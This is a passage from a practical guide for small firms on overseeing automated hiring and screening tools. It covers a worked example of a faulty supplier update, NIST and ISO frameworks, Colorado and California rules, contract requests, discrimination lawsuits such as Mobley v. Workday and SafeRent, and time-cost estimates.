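If a test finds one to three errors, the business fixes the problem and retests the tool, following the same rule that applied at the strict level before first use. Until the retest is done, the manager can't let the output count against anyone.

### An update that changes the rankings

Suppose Tool A's supplier releases version 5.3 on 1 March. It considers the change a minor fix and doesn't tell its customers.

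On 29 March the assistant does his monthly check and sees that the version number no longer matches the page. By then 24 people have applied under the new version. He reruns the reference set that afternoon. Version 5.3 labels nine of the 60 suitable applicants unsuitable, whereas version 5.2, with the setting for foreign certificates on, had labelled all 60 correctly.

All nine had worked part-time. The new version seems to count two years at 20 hours a week as one year of experience. Nine changes in the same direction would be unlikely if the update had only shuffled borderline cases at random (p ≈ 0.004). Nine errors is also well above the limit of three, so he switches the ranking off and emails the manager and the owner. Hiring continues because the manager was already reading every application.

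The log contains the 24 applications. On first reading, the manager marked four people "interview" and 20 "reject". After she saw the ranking, she changed two of the four to "reject" and wrote "less experience than I thought". Both applicants had worked part-time. Her rule was to change her mind only for a reason she could find in the application. She had found one, but she had looked for it because of the ranking.

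The outside adviser reads the 22 rejected applications without seeing the ranks or the manager's marks, which takes just under two hours. The adviser would interview only the same two people. One has already taken another job, and the other comes for an interview the following week. The agency writes to all 22 because every letter had quoted a rank from the faulty version.

Three weeks later the supplier releases version 5.4. The manager tests it on new cases, including some extra part-time workers, and the owner approves the restart. The assistant now spends a minute each week checking the version number, so an unannounced update should affect about six applicants before he notices, compared with 24 this time.

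If the manager had still been reading only the top 30, this fault could have lasted for years. If most of the part-time workers were women, the agency might have been discriminating against them without knowing it.

### What to take from NIST, ISO and official guides

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its free, voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It divides the work into four functions. "Govern" covers roles and rules, "map" covers what a tool is for and whom it affects, "measure" covers testing and tracking, and "manage" covers what the firm does about the results, including switching a tool off. The agency can use these four headings to look for gaps in its own documents. The framework also breaks each function into many detailed outcomes, most of which a firm of 25 can skip.

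ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for managing AI across an organisation. Firms must buy the text and can pay an outside auditor to certify that they follow it. The ideas worth borrowing are an assessment of how each tool affects people, a regular internal check by someone who doesn't run the tool, and a written record of what the firm changed after a failure. Certification rarely makes sense for a firm this size unless a big customer insists on it. A supplier's certificate also deserves some caution, because it covers how the supplier manages AI and doesn't show that Tool A can recognise a good carer.

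Colorado's first AI law offered a defence to companies that followed either framework and had found and fixed their own violations. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) explains that the new Act drops this defence, along with the required risk-management programme and yearly impact assessments. Crenshaw wants the state to presume that businesses following the NIST framework comply with the law. That would give small firms some certainty, but a firm can fill in every heading of the framework and still use a ranking that fails one suitable applicant in seven.

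Governments have also published shorter guides. Australia's National AI Centre released its Guidance for AI Adoption in October 2025, with a version for organisations that are just starting to use AI and templates for an AI policy and a register of tools. New Zealand's business ministry published Responsible AI Guidance for Businesses in July 2025. Both guides are general, so they help more with the one-page record than with testing a reviewer who sees 40 flags a year. AI Forum New Zealand, an industry body, gives even shorter advice, suggesting that businesses write override procedures for each tool and choose systems that people can pause.

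### What to ask for in a contract

| Ask for | What the agency wants | If the supplier refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of updates | 30 days' warning of any change that could affect rankings or flags, and the old version in the meantime | Check the version weekly and rerun the reference set |
| Access to logs | Every output, with its date, version and the data behind it, for at least three years | Save a copy of each ranking |
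| Help with appeals | The main reasons for one person's output within five working days | Never let that output count against anyone |
| The right to leave | Cancellation within 30 days if the tool fails the agency's test, with the data in a common format | Pay monthly, even if it costs more |

Colorado's Act gives deployers part of this. Suppliers must tell them about updates likely to affect a tool's outputs or performance in a way that matters for its intended use, and must provide instructions for monitoring and human review. However, suppliers only have to give notice "within a reasonable time", which could be after the update has gone live. Bug fixes that don't materially affect the outputs are exempt, but the supplier is the first to decide which fixes qualify and can get this wrong, as it did in the example above.

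These duties also apply only if the supplier marketed, configured, sold or licensed the tool for such decisions. If the manager used Tool C to rank applicants, the chatbot's supplier might have no duties to her, but the agency would still have all the duties of a deployer.

Help with explanations matters because Colorado expects a deployer to explain the tool's role in an adverse decision. California has gone further on discipline with SB 947, which the National Law Review reports Governor Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, Californian employers can't use an automated system to discipline or dismiss people if a human reviewer can't independently verify or corroborate its output. A Californian agency would have to stop using Tool B if the supplier couldn't show which absences led to a flag and nobody could check the flag another way.

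A firm with 25 staff will rarely get a software company to rewrite its standard terms. But the firm can email these four requests to each supplier before it pays, keep the answers and buy from the supplier that gives the best ones.

### Who answers when a tool discriminates

The most closely watched case is *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit against one of the largest suppliers of HR software. Four named applicants allege that Workday's screening tools disadvantage people because of their race, sex, age or disability. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the tools include HiredScore Spotlight, Fetch and Candidate Skills Match. The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* reports that Judge Rita Lin has dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those based on disparate impact.

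The current dispute is about whether the applicants can sue together. More than 15,000 people have joined a group claiming age discrimination, but the judge has certified it only conditionally. In September 2026 the applicants asked her to approve wider classes that could include millions of people. Workday opposed this in November and also asked her to break up the age group. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* reports Workday's argument that the applicants haven't shown it made hiring decisions for its customers. The judge is due to hold a hearing on the classes in March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminated against anyone.

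Workday denies the claims and says that its customers keep full control of hiring. That defence is a problem for a small customer, because if the supplier only provided a tool, the employer made the decisions and has to answer for them. An applicant can also sue the employer whatever the outcome of the claims against Workday.

In an earlier ruling in the case, in June 2026, the judge decided that Workday didn't have to hand over its bias-testing data because attorney-client privilege protected it, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. A supplier that tests through its lawyers may also refuse to share the results with customers, because it could lose that protection by doing so. Before buying, the agency should ask whether the supplier has separate test results that it gives to customers. If it doesn't, the agency can't check the claim "we rigorously test our products".

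Landlords can learn more from SafeRent, an American company that scores rental applicants. Renters sued it in Massachusetts, alleging that its scores disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by relying on credit history and ignoring the housing vouchers that would cover much of their rent. In November 2024 a federal judge approved a settlement of about $2.3 million. SafeRent admitted no wrongdoing but agreed that for five years it would not score applicants with vouchers unless outside experts had validated the score.

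One of the renters, Mary Louis, had years of good references. The Associated Press reported that the management company told her it didn't accept appeals and couldn't override the screening result. A landlord who works this way lets the tool make the decision and has nobody who can correct it. The settlement also shows why landlords need another way to assess people, since a supplier may have to withdraw a score at short notice.

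Colorado limits a firm's ability to pass the risk on through an indemnity, a promise by one party to pay the other's losses. According to Lowenstein Sandler, the Act makes suppliers and deployers liable for unlawful discrimination based on their relative fault under existing laws. It also voids any contract term between them that shields a party from liability for its own discrimination through a covered tool.

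Suppose a court awards an applicant $50,000 and finds the supplier 60% at fault for a biased ranking and the agency 40% at fault for ignoring a warning about it. The agency's share is $20,000, and it can't use the contract to make the supplier pay that. The supplier also can't use its standard terms to make the agency pay the other $30,000, which is probably the more valuable protection for a small firm. A lawyer should check older contracts for both kinds of clause. The agency should also ask its insurer whether its policy covers claims that involve automated tools.

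### What the agency spends and saves

The figures below are estimates, in hours. They add the time for the checks in the calendar to the agency's review and appeal times calculated earlier.

| | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up, once | 50 | 20 | 2 |
| Reviews, or writing and checking letters | 29 | 15 | 2 |
| Explanations and appeals | 17 | 2 | 0 |
| Monitoring | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| **Total each year** | **55** | **25** | **3** |
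| **Same work each year without the tool** | **25** | **34** | **5** |

Most of the set-up time for Tool A is spent having two people read two sets of old applications. Without Tool A, the manager would read 300 applications at five minutes each. Without Tool B, she would look through 300 monthly attendance records and have the same conversations with carers. Without Tool C, she would write 30 invitations at ten minutes each.

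Tool B saves eight or nine hours a year, so it takes more than two years to make up the time spent setting it up. Tool C takes two hours to set up and saves at least that much in the first year.

Tool A takes about 30 more hours of the agency's time than it saves. That comparison seems harsh, because 17 of the hours it requires go on explanations and appeals that would benefit applicants with or without software. If the agency offered those anyway, the tool would still take about 13 hours more than it saves. It appeared to save 22.5 hours a year because the manager read only the top 30 applications and left 270 unread.

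The ranking could still be worth keeping as a second check on the manager's decisions. If replacing a carer who leaves early takes more than 30 hours of advertising, interviewing and training, one better hire a year would save more time than keeping the ranking takes. The owner decides to keep Tool A for a year and then check the log for any decision it improved.

### If a firm can't afford this

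Crenshaw predicts that some small businesses will have to give up AI tools or leave the Colorado market. He adds that a firm with few staff will struggle to find a reviewer independent of the original decision-maker. Mondaq's *The Statute Was The Threat. The Rule Is The Invoice* similarly criticizes the August draft for not exempting small businesses. A community lender with no compliance department would have to follow the same rules as a national bank that has one.

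The agency's figures support much of this. It needs 72 hours to set up three tools and 83 hours a year to run them, and the outside adviser charges for some of that time.

A firm can reduce a tool's influence instead of running the safeguards. If the agency had switched off Tool A's ranking on the first day, it would have avoided the 50 hours of set-up and the monitoring, and instead spent 25 hours a year reading applications. Most small firms can do this because they have few enough cases for a person to read them all. Switching off the ranking also removes most of the legal work that comes with the tool, though discrimination law still applies to the manager's own decisions.

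A quick human sign-off isn't enough, though. Somebody has to read the original material before seeing the score, or decide without it.

Switching a tool off also has drawbacks. On the test cases, the manager made more mistakes than the tool did. A firm with 3,000 applications can't read them all, though it could close the advert sooner or pick 300 at random and read those properly. Some small lenders have little to go on besides a credit score, so they need other evidence, such as bank statements, before they can reduce its influence.

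A firm with only ten hours a year for these safeguards could spend two hours listing its tools and switching off every score and ranking it doesn't need, and one hour writing a page for each remaining tool. It could spend five hours reading the applications of 59 people a tool rejected, chosen at random, and keep two hours for handling objections. That falls well short of the strict level, so the firm still shouldn't let a tool decide who gets a job. But it would have a good chance of discovering if the tool was turning down suitable people.

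Firms that use the same product could also share the testing. If ten care agencies split Tool A's 50 hours of set-up, each would spend about five. They would have to agree on what makes a carer suitable, and remove names and other identifying details from the applications before sharing them. Each agency would still need to measure the tool's influence on its own manager, because the other agencies can't tell whether she reads the applications before looking at the ranking.
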